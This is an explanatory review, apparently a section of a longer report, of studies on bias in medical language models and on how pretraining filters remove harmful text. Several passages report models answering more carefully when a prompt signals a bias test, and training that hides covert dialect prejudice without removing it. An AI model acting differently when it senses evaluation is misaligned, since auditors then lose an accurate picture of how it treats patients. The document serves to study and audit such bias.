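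The pain audit by Young and Matthews, for example, includes a 24-year-old having a sickle cell pain crisis among its six cases. This patient is much like the one in the experiment by Goddu and colleagues, in which stigmatising notes led trainee doctors to choose weaker treatment. Young and Matthews changed the patient's race, sex and name but not the description of the patient's behaviour, so their audit can't show whether the models would react to stigmatising notes as the trainees did.

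Wording can also lead to unequal treatment by race that the audit misses. Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatising terms 0.67 percentage points more often in notes on Black patients. If each such note lowered the chance of strong pain relief by 30 points, as in the invented example, Black patients would receive it 0.2 points less often on average, but the audit would still show no difference. This racial gap is tiny, and most of the harm falls on patients of any race whose notes contain the phrase.

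An auditor can look for stigma by keeping the patient the same and changing the description. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with clinical notes in *Artificial Intolerance* and found that stigmatising language skews models' decisions.

### Acceptable answers to direct questions

Developers train chatbots to respond carefully when a question concerns race, disability or illness. A prompt that states the patient's group may trigger this caution, so the model may behave better in the audit than in ordinary use.

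Xi Wang, Yujia Zhou and Guangyu Zhou tested this for illness in a 2026 study in *Nature Health*. They first gave six models standard questionnaires about stigma, with items such as the claim that a lack of self-discipline causes mental illness. Bucci (2026) reports in *Lo stigma sociale di certe diagnosi e l'incognita IA* that the models' answers were less stigmatising than those of a human comparison sample of 56,612 people.

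The researchers then asked the models to complete 51 short stories, which produced 61,200 decisions. In one story, Nick applies for a room in a shared flat, seems ideal, and mentions something about his health. The model has to write what the flatmates did after discussing him privately. The flatmates were more likely to welcome Nick when he said he was healthy than when he said he had HIV or a mental illness. Overall, the models were 13 to 17 times more likely to write a negative story about a character with a health condition, according to SafetyNews New Zealand's *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care* (2026).

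When 399 people completed the same stories, they were up to 23 times more likely to write a negative one if the character had a health condition. The models therefore showed less stigma than people on both tests, but their good questionnaire answers did not predict their stories. The ratios are also a poor guide to how common negative stories were, because an increase from 1% to 15% and an increase from 5% to 75% are both fifteenfold.

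When the model writes stories in which flatmates turn Nick away, it may instead be predicting how people behave, and many people do reject flatmates with HIV. That would still be a problem in a system that drafts letters or summarises applications, but it isn't the same as the model recommending rejection. Asking the model to choose between applicants, or to write the reply to Nick, would distinguish prediction from recommendation.

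Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, also avoided direct questions. They gave ten models two groups and a list of words, and told them to assign each word to one of the groups. The bias score is the share of favourable words given to the first group, plus the share of unfavourable words given to the second, minus 1. An even split scores 0, and a complete stereotype scores 1. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.997 when it assigned words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" to White and African American patients.

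This method has its own weakness because it has no option for words that fit both groups or neither, and the model may respond as if asked for the stereotype. Young and Matthews cite an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which switching between rating people separately and ranking them against each other changed the results as much as the demographic labels did.

How far such associations affect decisions is also unclear. Jia and colleagues conclude that stronger associations predict discriminatory choices, but their figures indicate the opposite. For gender, they report an odds ratio of 0.055, which means the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 18 times lower for each one-point increase in the association score. They suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger safety training and subtle ones do not. The health insurance results fit that explanation. ChatGPT-4o made the strongest possible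 association between insurance status and the stereotyped words, but its decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype. A high association score is therefore a reason to test a model's decisions, but it cannot replace that test.

### Bias triggered by dialect

The best-known evidence that training can hide a bias without removing it comes from a 2024 study of dialect. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgments about the writer without stating the writer's race. The models judged speakers of African American English less favourably. According to KevinMD's *AI bias in health care reads the writer not the symptom* (2026), training on human feedback taught models to refuse overtly racist statements but left the dialect prejudice in place. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, an assessment of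 language models for emergency triage, cites the study as evidence that covert bias may be more harmful than overt bias because it is harder to detect.

The models in that study are now old, but later work points in a similar direction. KevinMD describes an experiment with patients' messages written to imitate limited English, health anxiety or low literacy. The models made more errors on these messages, particularly for women, while human clinicians' recommendations did not change. Young and Matthews cite a study in which nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) could infer demographic identity from the prose of CVs with the identifying details removed. These studies extend the earlier finding but do not replicate it, because neither tested African American English.

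Some evidence also goes against the idea that explicit labels mask racial bias. Young and Matthews predicted that models would rate pain lower and recommend strong opioids less often when only a name suggested that the patient was not White, but the names made no detectable difference. Caution about labels may therefore matter less for race in pain treatment than for illness in everyday stories. But a name is a weaker signal than a page of dialect, and Young and Matthews used only two names per group. They also cite Tonneau and colleagues' study of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. An auditor who tests one cue can't assume the result holds for the others.

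### Averages that hide a condition

D is an average over cases, so an effect confined to one condition can almost disappear. Suppose two of an audit's 50 cases mention addiction. If the model is 20 percentage points less likely to offer Black patients an opioid in those two cases and treats the races equally in the other 48, D is 20 × 2/50 = 0.8 points. Few audits could distinguish that from noise. If no case mentions addiction, the effect does not appear at all.

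Broad headings such as "mental illness" cause the same problem. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in which chatbots read descriptions of people with different conditions, then answered questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with the person. The chatbots showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. A single score for mental illness would understate the stigma towards the first two and overstate it for depression.

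These were direct questions, the kind models supposedly answer well. The Stanford study compared conditions with each other, while Xi Wang and colleagues compared models with people, so both results can be true. A model may express less stigma than the public and still rank schizophrenia below depression. Direct questions are still worth asking if the auditor reports each condition separately.

An average can also hide a strong bias, sometimes because an opposite bias offsets it. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, a category covering healthcare systems had a mean association score of 0.09, close to neutral. It included a comparison of Western with traditional Chinese medicine, in which ChatGPT-4o scored 0.98 in favour of Western medicine, and a comparison of types of psychotherapy that scored in the opposite direction. The category for health conditions averaged 0.36, but ChatGPT-4o scored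 about 1 on disability.

Stigma may vary in type as well as strength. Bucci reports that, in the *Nature Health* stories, the models tended to connect HIV and psychiatric conditions with danger or social distance, and to present people with back pain or high blood pressure as pitiable or less competent. An audit that only checks whether an output is hostile would miss the second pattern, even though patients whom a system presents as incompetent may lose a say in their own treatment.

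### Why demographic audits are still necessary

Racial and gender bias is still an unsolved problem. Docking and colleagues had two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, invent patients with 18 medical conditions, and compared the patients' race and gender with US statistics. If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black and the true figure was 40%, the model's error would be +20 points. The median error for Black patients across the 18 conditions was +44 points for o3-mini and +31 for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study had found +15 for GPT-4. The median error for women was −27 points for o3-mini and −23 for DeepSeek-R1.

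The exaggeration may arise because the models pick a typical patient each time instead of a representative sample, much as they would at a low temperature. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model said that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group but gave no figures. A medical student who learned from such cases would get a distorted idea of who gets these diseases.

Docking and colleagues counted the patients that models invented. They did not test whether swapping a patient's demographic label changed a model's answer, so their result does not contradict the pain audit by Young and Matthews. A model might invent sarcoidosis patients who are nearly all Black and still recommend the same treatment for a White patient with the disease, so an auditor needs to run both tests.

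Even audits that swap labels on similar material can disagree. An earlier group, also led by a researcher named Young, used 40 real cases from the hospital database MIMIC-IV and found that race and sex did not affect the pain ratings or opioid recommendations of GPT-4 and Gemini. Jia and colleagues changed demographic labels in case reports from the same database and report discriminatory shifts in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations at a rate of 90%. The models and tasks differed, so neither result refutes the other, but finding no bias on one task is weak evidence that there is none on another.

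In a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*, Chen and Alsentzer argue that traditional audits fall short because language models take in complex text and produce human-like text. They propose guidelines for categorising and detecting biases, and apply them to software that drafts replies to patients' messages and to mental health chatbots, both already in use.

Chatbots and software that drafts replies to patients need different tests. The drafting software may read the patient's record as well as the message. An auditor can change the race in the record, replace "addict" with a neutral phrase, or rewrite the message in another dialect, and should make these changes one at a time to find out which one alters the reply. A chatbot may have no record to read, so the auditor should vary the condition the user discloses and the way the user writes. Both systems write paragraphs instead of answering yes or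 no, so two replies will nearly always differ somewhere. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences count, such as whether the reply offers an appointment, questions the patient's account or warns of danger.

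## Testing with notes that differ only in wording

To find out whether stigmatising language affects a model, an auditor can reverse the demographic audit, keeping the patient the same and changing the wording. In the audit's notation, with w₀ for a neutral note and w₁ for a stigmatising one, the test estimates

W = average over cases of [ y(x, g, w₁) − y(x, g, w₀) ].

If two notes have the same clinical facts and group label, only the wording can explain a difference in a model's outputs beyond chance. Huang and colleagues published such a test on nine models in May 2026. The main difficulty is keeping the clinical facts the same, as the notes they used show.

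### Writing the matched notes

Huang and colleagues chose four conditions that attract stigma. Doctors often suspect people with sickle cell disease of seeking drugs, and many people blame patients for obesity or for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). Fibromyalgia causes widespread pain, but no laboratory test detects it, so people often don't believe patients who have it.

For each condition, clinical experts wrote one neutral note about an invented patient. They then wrote 21 stigmatising substitutions for parts of it, seven of each type:

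| Type | What the wording does | Stigmatising version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Questions the patient's credibility | "claims to be following a low-sodium diet" | "has been following a low-sodium diet" |
| Blame | Puts a missed treatment or poor result down to personal failings | "failed to schedule the endoscopy" | "has not yet scheduled the endoscopy" |
| Maligning | Insults or stereotypes the patient | "Based on a Google search" | "Based on his own research" |

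The researchers varied the dose, meaning the number of substitutions in a note. Five versions contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 substitutions from the mixed pool, and nine contained 1, 4 or 7 substitutions of just one of the three types. With the neutral note, that makes 15 versions.

Each version had 128 copies with different combinations of name, age, gender and race. All the sickle cell patients were Black, so those copies varied the gender of the patient's partner instead of race. This made 15 × 128 = 1,920 queries per model and condition, or 69,120 in total. Because every version appeared with every demographic combination, the same answers can be used to measure the effects of both wording and demographics.

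### Scoring the answers

For each note, the model chose one of four courses of action, listed in shuffled order. The options for the sickle cell patient were ketorolac (a non-opioid painkiller), 4 mg of morphine, 1 mg of hydromorphone (a stronger opioid) and 4 mg of hydromorphone. The least intensive option scored 0, the two middle ones 50 each and the most intensive 100.

In an invented example, a model picks the top option for 70 of 100 neutral notes and a middle option for the other 30, for an average score of 85. With stigmatising notes, it picks the top option 40 times, a middle option 40 times and the bottom option 20 times. The average falls to 60, so the effect of the wording is −25 points.

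The second measure was the PASS, a questionnaire on clinicians' attitudes originally developed for sickle cell pain crises. Its ten items, each rated from 1 to 5, include how much respect the clinician has for the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort. A higher total means a more favourable attitude.

To compare wording with demographics, Huang and colleagues used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are related:

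V = √( χ² / (N × (k − 1)) ).

N is the number of answers, and k is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns in the table of answers. χ² is the sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected, where the expected counts are those that would occur if wording and treatment were unrelated. V is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if wording completely determines treatment.

The earlier invented model recommends strong pain relief for 80 of 100 patients with neutral notes and 50 of 100 with stigmatising ones, which gives a χ² of 19.8 and a V of 0.31. If changing the patient's race only lowered the number from 80 to 76, V would be 0.05. V has no sign, so readers need the treatment scores to tell whether patients received more or less. For the attitude totals, the researchers used η², the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for.

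### How the nine models responded

All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence caused a statistically significant change, and the effect grew as the number of sentences rose to seven. Attitude scores fell for every model and every condition, even where treatment choices stayed fairly stable.

Doubt had the largest effect on treatment, but blame lowered attitude scores the most, closely followed by maligning. Treatment scores fell furthest for fibromyalgia, then obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their treatment choices most and GLM-5.0 least. Attitude scores fell most for Gemini 3.0 Flash and least for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

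The one-sentence result matters most in practice, because one or two such phrases may be common in a note, while 21 are probably rare. Himmelstein and colleagues found listed terms in only 2.5% of admission notes, but a study cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on their type. However, a statistically significant effect can still be small, and the steep falls seen with many phrases are weak evidence about ordinary notes.

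The attitude scores are harder to interpret than the treatment choices and are weaker evidence of harm. One PASS item asks how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a model that has just read "noncompliant" several times has been given the answer. This may be why blame lowered the scores most. Huang and colleagues conclude that stigmatising language damages a model's underlying representation of the patient, but they measured only its answers to a questionnaire.

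### Wording compared with demographics

Wording affected both measures far more than any demographic variable did. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the main source of unequal care from AI is shifting from overt demographic prejudice to covert bias in wording.

However, the comparison favours wording over race, because a stigmatising note could contain up to 21 changed passages, while the patient's race was a single word. A fairer test would compare one stigmatising phrase with one changed race label. The sickle cell notes also can't be used to measure an effect of race, since every patient in them was Black.

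Demographic effects can be very large on other cases. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms of persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Huang and colleagues also tested, recommended the emergency room for 96.7% of young men but only 6.7% of women of the same age. The gap disappeared at age 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and to consider a tumour or other mass in men.

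In Wong's test, the patient's gender changed the likely diagnosis. The sickle cell and cirrhosis notes already state the diagnosis, which leaves less room for such an effect. Wong used only one set of symptoms, so the gap may be larger or smaller with others, but the result still refutes any general claim that current models ignore demographics.

### Facts that changed with the tone

Huang and colleagues state that all objective clinical parameters, such as vital signs and laboratory results, were identical in the two versions. That is true of the vital signs and laboratory results. Several other pairs differ in substance as well as tone:

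| Neutral version | Stigmatising version | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | How often it happens, and whether he runs out |
| "was unable to get his last hydroxyurea refill" | "has been poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" | One missed refill became a pattern |
| "Range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "Poor effort with range of motion testing" | A sign of pain became an unreliable test |
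| "seems distressed" | "has been cussing at nurse" | A new event |

A doctor might reasonably prescribe differently for someone who often runs out of oxycodone early than for someone who sometimes needs an extra tablet. If a model does the same, it is responding at least partly to a difference in the facts. The stigmatising sickle cell note also leaves out information, saying only that the patient comes in "frequently", while the neutral note gives the number of pain crises per year.

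This objection applies less to the phrases that express doubt. "Claims to be following a low-sodium diet", for example, describes the same diet as the neutral version. Doubt also had the largest effect on treatment, so the central finding holds up better than the results for blame and maligning.

A defender of the models could reply that a doctor's doubt is information, since a doctor who writes "claims" may have had a reason that the note doesn't mention. Models also give weight to doctors' opinions. In *ROUNDS* (2026), researchers showed models all the clinical evidence and then suggested a wrong diagnosis. On the dataset with the largest gap, average accuracy was 34.1% when the suggestion came from a clinician and 61.0% when it came from a layperson. A control with one model, GPT-5-mini, kept the wording of the advice the same and changed only its stated source, and accuracy was still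 lower when the source was a clinician.

But trusting a clinician's doubt is only useful if the doubt is accurate. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found that clinicians express doubt more often about Black patients, so a model that trusts it would pass on any prejudice behind it. A model should discount a patient's account only when there is a stated reason.

An auditor can remove pairs that differ in fact by asking clinicians to list the facts in each version separately, then dropping any pair whose lists differ. A further control, which Huang and colleagues did not have, would show how much the model reacts to rewording of any kind. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), which studies how AI-written notes affect the models that read them, includes a neutral rephrase, in which a model rewords a passage but keeps every finding, the certainty of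 each one, the order and the approximate length. If a neutral rephrase lowers the treatment score by 5 points and a stigmatising version lowers it by 12, the stigmatising language accounts for roughly 7 of those 12 points.

### More care and better care

The scoring awards the most points for the most intensive care, so it can't detect overtreatment. In the obesity case, an MRI scan plus a referral to a surgeon scores 100 and continuing the current plan scores 0. Some doctors would continue the current plan, since the patient has tried physical therapy for only six weeks and hasn't started the water-based therapy his doctor recommended. If the neutral note led a model to order too much care, a stigmatising note that led it to order less could bring it closer to good practice, but the lower score would still count as harm.

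Models may well recommend too much care. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that the tests and referrals models recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) instead compares models with the majority view of physicians. Some of its cases rewrite a patient's message in an uncertain tone. The rewrite led to unnecessary care for a patient with stomach pain and too little care for another who had trouble swallowing, though the majority view didn't change in either case. On a scale that gives more intensive care a higher score, the first error would look like an improvement.

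A difference in scores between the two versions is still a fault if their facts are the same, because a patient's care should not depend on which doctor wrote the note. The scores cannot show which version led to the better decision. To determine that, physicians would need to mark the acceptable options before the test.

Testing human readers on the same notes would also provide a comparison with the models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or the style of the text changed. Huang and colleagues write that models "inherit and exacerbate" human bias, but they have no evidence for "exacerbate" because they didn't test human readers on their notes.

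Making a model choose from four options may also distort its decisions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, criticise an earlier test of ChatGPT Health for forcing the model to choose between A, B, C and D and preventing it from asking questions. The stigma test used the same format for both versions of each note, so the format alone can't explain why the model's decisions differed between them. But it could make the difference larger or smaller than it would be in a system that writes free text.

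### One patient per condition

The 1,920 queries for cirrhosis all describe essentially the same man with swollen legs. The 128 copies show that the effect does not depend on his name or race, but because they amount to a single case, they can't show that it would occur in another patient with cirrhosis.

The ranking of conditions is therefore weak evidence. Huang and colleagues plausibly suggest that fibromyalgia was worst affected because it has no objective markers, so a model has little evidence to weigh against the doctor's doubt. But in the fibromyalgia case the model also has to decide whether to complete forms for adjustments at work, which depends heavily on believing the patient. The difference could come from the disease, the decision or the particular phrases.

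The sickle cell note closely follows the one that trainee doctors read in the 2018 experiment by Goddu and colleagues, including the McDonald's and the girlfriend's shoes. The models' pretraining data may have included that paper and its conclusion. If the models recognised the note as a test of bias, that could help explain why treatment scores fell least for sickle cell disease.

An auditor running the same number of queries would learn more from 32 patients with four demographic variants each than from one patient with 128 variants. The analysis should treat each patient, not each query, as one observation.

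### Extended reasoning and rewriting

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies, each on the model whose treatment choices had changed most for that condition. The first was to set reasoning to high or maximum, after switching it off or setting it to the minimum in the main test. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. It helped less at high doses, and with Gemini on the cirrhosis case the benefit almost disappeared. The main results may therefore overstate the bias of a system that runs with reasoning switched on.

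The second remedy was self-rewriting, in which the model rewrote the note in neutral language and then made its decision from the new version. This helped less than extended reasoning. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language but are influenced by it. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026) fits that view. It reports that models classified such language with only 56% to 69% accuracy, depending on the type of note. Accuracy improved when researchers gave the models an example, and the rewriting prompt contained definitions but no examples.

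The factual differences between the notes offer another explanation. The prompt required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. A model that follows those instructions cannot change "in our ED frequently" to eight to ten crises a year, because the number is not in the note it is rewriting. It also has to keep the overuse of oxycodone in some form. Even a perfect rewrite would therefore differ from the neutral note, and missing information would account for some of the apparent failure. Comparing the rewritten notes with the originals, fact by fact, would show how much.

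The researchers did not try a separate model for rewriting because they consider it largely impractical in hospitals. This is debatable, since developers already run separate guardrail models alongside chatbots. Even a better rewriter, though, would not recover facts the original author left out.

### Triage with real emergency records

A study from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas avoids two of these weaknesses by using real patients and outcomes. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026 as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. The records came from the emergency departments of Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

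Researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source models which of the two should have priority. With neutral records, all three models did well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model changed its choice. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, as Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

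Describing the patient as a frequent visitor moved the model's choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons and caused harmful changes in every model and dataset. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies moved the choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful changes. This result also serves as a control, suggesting that not just any added detail produces the effect.

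The outcomes show that a model that changes its choice has made the worse decision, because it has put a patient who would deteriorate behind one who would not. This doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned badly. If frequent visitors are generally less likely to deteriorate, a model could have a sound statistical reason to lower their priority and still be wrong about these patients, whom the researchers selected because they deteriorated.

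Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatising versions of a detail, and the stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But in the examples UT Southwestern gives, the facts differ between the two versions even more than in those of Huang and colleagues. "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" became "17 visits in the past 12 months", which contains no pejorative word. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" became "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describes a different medical situation. The study is therefore good evidence that details associated with stigma can mislead a model, but much weaker evidence about the effect of wording.

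The effects also varied widely between models. Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patient outcomes before using it. The models chose between two patients at a time, so the effect on a full waiting room is unknown.

### Newer models

Several of the nine models Huang and colleagues tested already have successors. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (October 2026) used GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, where Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. That paper tested how well models detect stigma in online posts, not whether stigma changes their decisions. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the matched-wording test on newer models.

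Rerunning the study would take little work, because Huang and colleagues released their code, notes and raw model outputs, and the full design needs 7,680 queries per model. Anyone repeating it could remove the pairs of notes that differ in facts as well as wording, add a neutral rephrase, and run each model with the reasoning setting that a hospital would use.

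## How pretraining filters decide what to remove

A developer who finds stigmatising language in a model's answers may want to remove it from the next model's training data. Existing filters are poorly suited to that because developers built them mainly to catch pornography, slurs and threats.

### Eight strategies

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data.

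| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections | BERT (Wikipedia and books) |
| Document seeding | Collect pages that people have recommended | GPT-3 (partly pages linked from popular Reddit posts) |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble a reference collection | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that scores above a threshold | OLMo |
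| Rule-based | Remove text that contains listed words | T5 |
| Web address list | Remove pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Ask people to choose sources or label text | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own standards | Gemini |

Three invented texts illustrate how the main kinds of filter differ. The first is a forum post in which someone calls a gay man a slur and tells him to leave town. The second is a clinic's web page about condoms and sexually transmitted infections. The third is a sentence from a hospital note: "Patient is noncompliant and claims his pain is 10/10." The next table shows how each filter would probably treat these texts, based on how it works.

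| Filter | Abusive post | Sex-education page | Clinical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Removed if the slur is listed | Removed if "sex" is listed | Kept |
| Toxicity classifier | Removed | Depends on the threshold | Kept |
| Quality filter | Often removed, for its style | Kept | Depends on the document around it |
| Web address list | Kept if the forum is an ordinary one | Usually kept | Kept |
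| Classifier that separates harm from discussion of harm | Removed | Kept | Kept |

Only the quality filter might remove the clinical sentence, and it would do so because hospital notes don't resemble Wikipedia, not because the sentence stigmatises anyone.

### Blocklists

The best-known blocklist is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers of C4, a large web corpus, deleted every document that contained a word on the list.

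Stranisci and Hardmeier ran this list on pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. The five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The list would therefore remove the sex-education page, as well as a medical form that asks for a patient's age and sex. They also tested HateBase, a list of hate terms whose most frequent matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". That list would probably keep the sex-education page but would remove a history of slavery and a wedding announcement.

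Some matches are harmless because the word has another meaning. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal.

A developer can make a blocklist less strict by setting a limit on how often listed words can occur in a page. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, sets the limit at a profanity ratio of 0.005, or about five words in a 1,000-word page. This protects a novel with one swear word. It would do less for a sex-education page if the list included sexual terms, because the page has to use them repeatedly.

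### Toxicity classifiers and thresholds

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to occur in toxic text. *Dolma* (2024) describes the corpus behind the OLMo models. Its developers used forum comments with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene" to train classifiers for hateful and sexually explicit text.

On Dolma's toxicity scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, while a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. But most of the scores the developers gave a set of Reddit comments were close to 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would have given similar results. The large losses come from very low thresholds, which can remove a text that only faintly resembles abuse.

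The abusive post would score above any sensible threshold. The clinical sentence would probably score near 0 because nothing in it resembles an angry forum comment. Scores for medical text about the body are harder to predict. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters, and only Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin to examine a wart.

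The researchers also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This suggests that filters remove a lot of acceptable text, but the figure probably overstates the problem because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Two students are also a small panel.

Some developers first run a filter that takes little compute, then use its scores to choose which texts get a more careful check. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing data for later stages of training, accepts any text that scores below 0.1 and rejects any that scores above 0.5. A language model can then judge the texts in between. For clinical, legal and social science text, *CuratorKIT* recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2, because such text often discusses sensitive subjects without being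 toxic.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which targets unwanted topics rather than toxic language, starts with a blocklist. Only documents with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents, go to a classifier. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model did. This design would keep many sex-education pages that a simple blocklist would remove. It would not help find stigmatising language, because a note with no listed words would never reach the classifier.

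### Quality filters

A quality filter measures how closely a document resembles a chosen set of reference texts, not how harmful it is. To build one, Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a classifier to distinguish 50,000 Wikipedia documents from 50,000 random web pages, then removed documents that looked too unlike Wikipedia. They built another the same way, replacing Wikipedia with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

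The Wikipedia version of the quality filter removed 15% of sentences but left about 90% of those that blocklists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. Random deletion at the same rate would have left 85%, so the filter was slightly worse than chance at removing flagged text. The OpenWebText version removed 45% of sentences and still left 69.3% of the flagged ones. Many of these sentences were probably harmless, since one of the blocklists matches "married to". But the results show that a developer can't rely on a quality filter to remove toxic text.

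Such a filter is even less likely to remove stigmatising language in formal prose. A journal article that calls patients noncompliant would stay in the corpus because it is written in the style of an encyclopedia.

### Web address lists

A filter can also remove text based only on where it came from. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) takes this approach because earlier classifiers had removed too much writing by minorities, and blocklists had removed too much legal and medical text.

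One pretraining filter started from a list of about 4.6 million web domains that was originally meant for universities to block. Almost 99% of the entries were adult sites, and only 390 were in the category for hate and racism. Such a list removes a lot of pornography but very little abuse, because an abusive post stays in the corpus unless it appeared on one of those few sites.

The developers also searched addresses for suspicious words, using three levels of severity:

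- **Strict:** the filter removes a page if a term such as "groupsex" appears anywhere in its address, even inside a longer word.
- **Hard:** a term such as "porn" must appear as a whole word.
- **Soft:** terms such as "sex" and "escort" count only if at least two of them appear.

A clinic whose address contains "sex-education" would therefore pass. The developers kept "ass" off the strict list because it would match "massachusetts".

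The list of blocked domains had errors too. In a test on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million. The developers checked every domain with more than 4,000 matches by hand and found harmless blogging platforms and pop culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but they accounted for a significant share of the removed pages. Checking the domains with the most removed text is better than checking a random sample, which would almost certainly have missed these errors.

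### Harmful text and text about harm

A page that helps people recover from an eating disorder uses many of the same words as a page that encourages one. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two by sorting pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". Topical pages, such as news reports, clinical guidelines and addiction rehabilitation resources, discuss a harmful subject without promoting it.

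One filter uses a long prompt that asks GPT-4o to judge whether a web page is toxic in any of five categories of harm. Its answers were compared with expert labels on 491 pages. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that the filter flags.

| Category | Precision | Recall | Toxic pages in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.89 | 0.87 | 41 |
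| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 21 |
| Ideological harm (such as misinformation) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 50 |
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 43 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 12 |

For toxic content overall, the prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 on the same pages. The comparison favours the prompt somewhat, because Mendu and colleagues refined it to do well on this kind of page and used categories that Perspective API was not designed for.

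The self-inflicted harm category includes substance abuse, so it is the closest of the five to stigma about addiction. It has the lowest precision, but that figure is based on roughly ten correct flags and seven false alarms, too few for a firm conclusion. For hate and violence, many of the errors involved pages that only reported a hateful incident.

Running GPT-4o on billions of pages would be very expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train a much smaller model, HarmFormer, which reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people, so HarmFormer may reproduce GPT-4o's mistakes. On a separate set of 1,680 texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.84, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless texts. The rate on ordinary web pages should be far lower, since most of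 them don't touch on the subjects these texts cover.

The distinction between topical and toxic pages matters because topical pages are often more common. *Towards Safer Pretraining* classifies 10.6% of pages in FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, as topical and 3.9% as toxic. A filter that removed both classes would discard almost three pages of discussion for every toxic page.

### What developers disclose

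Outsiders can check a filter only if its developer describes it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that disclosure has declined. Developers of early models such as BERT gave little thought to harmful text. A later group of developers published their filters and sometimes the data, and C4 is available in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Most of the recent reports are vague. Google's Gemma report, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but does not identify them.

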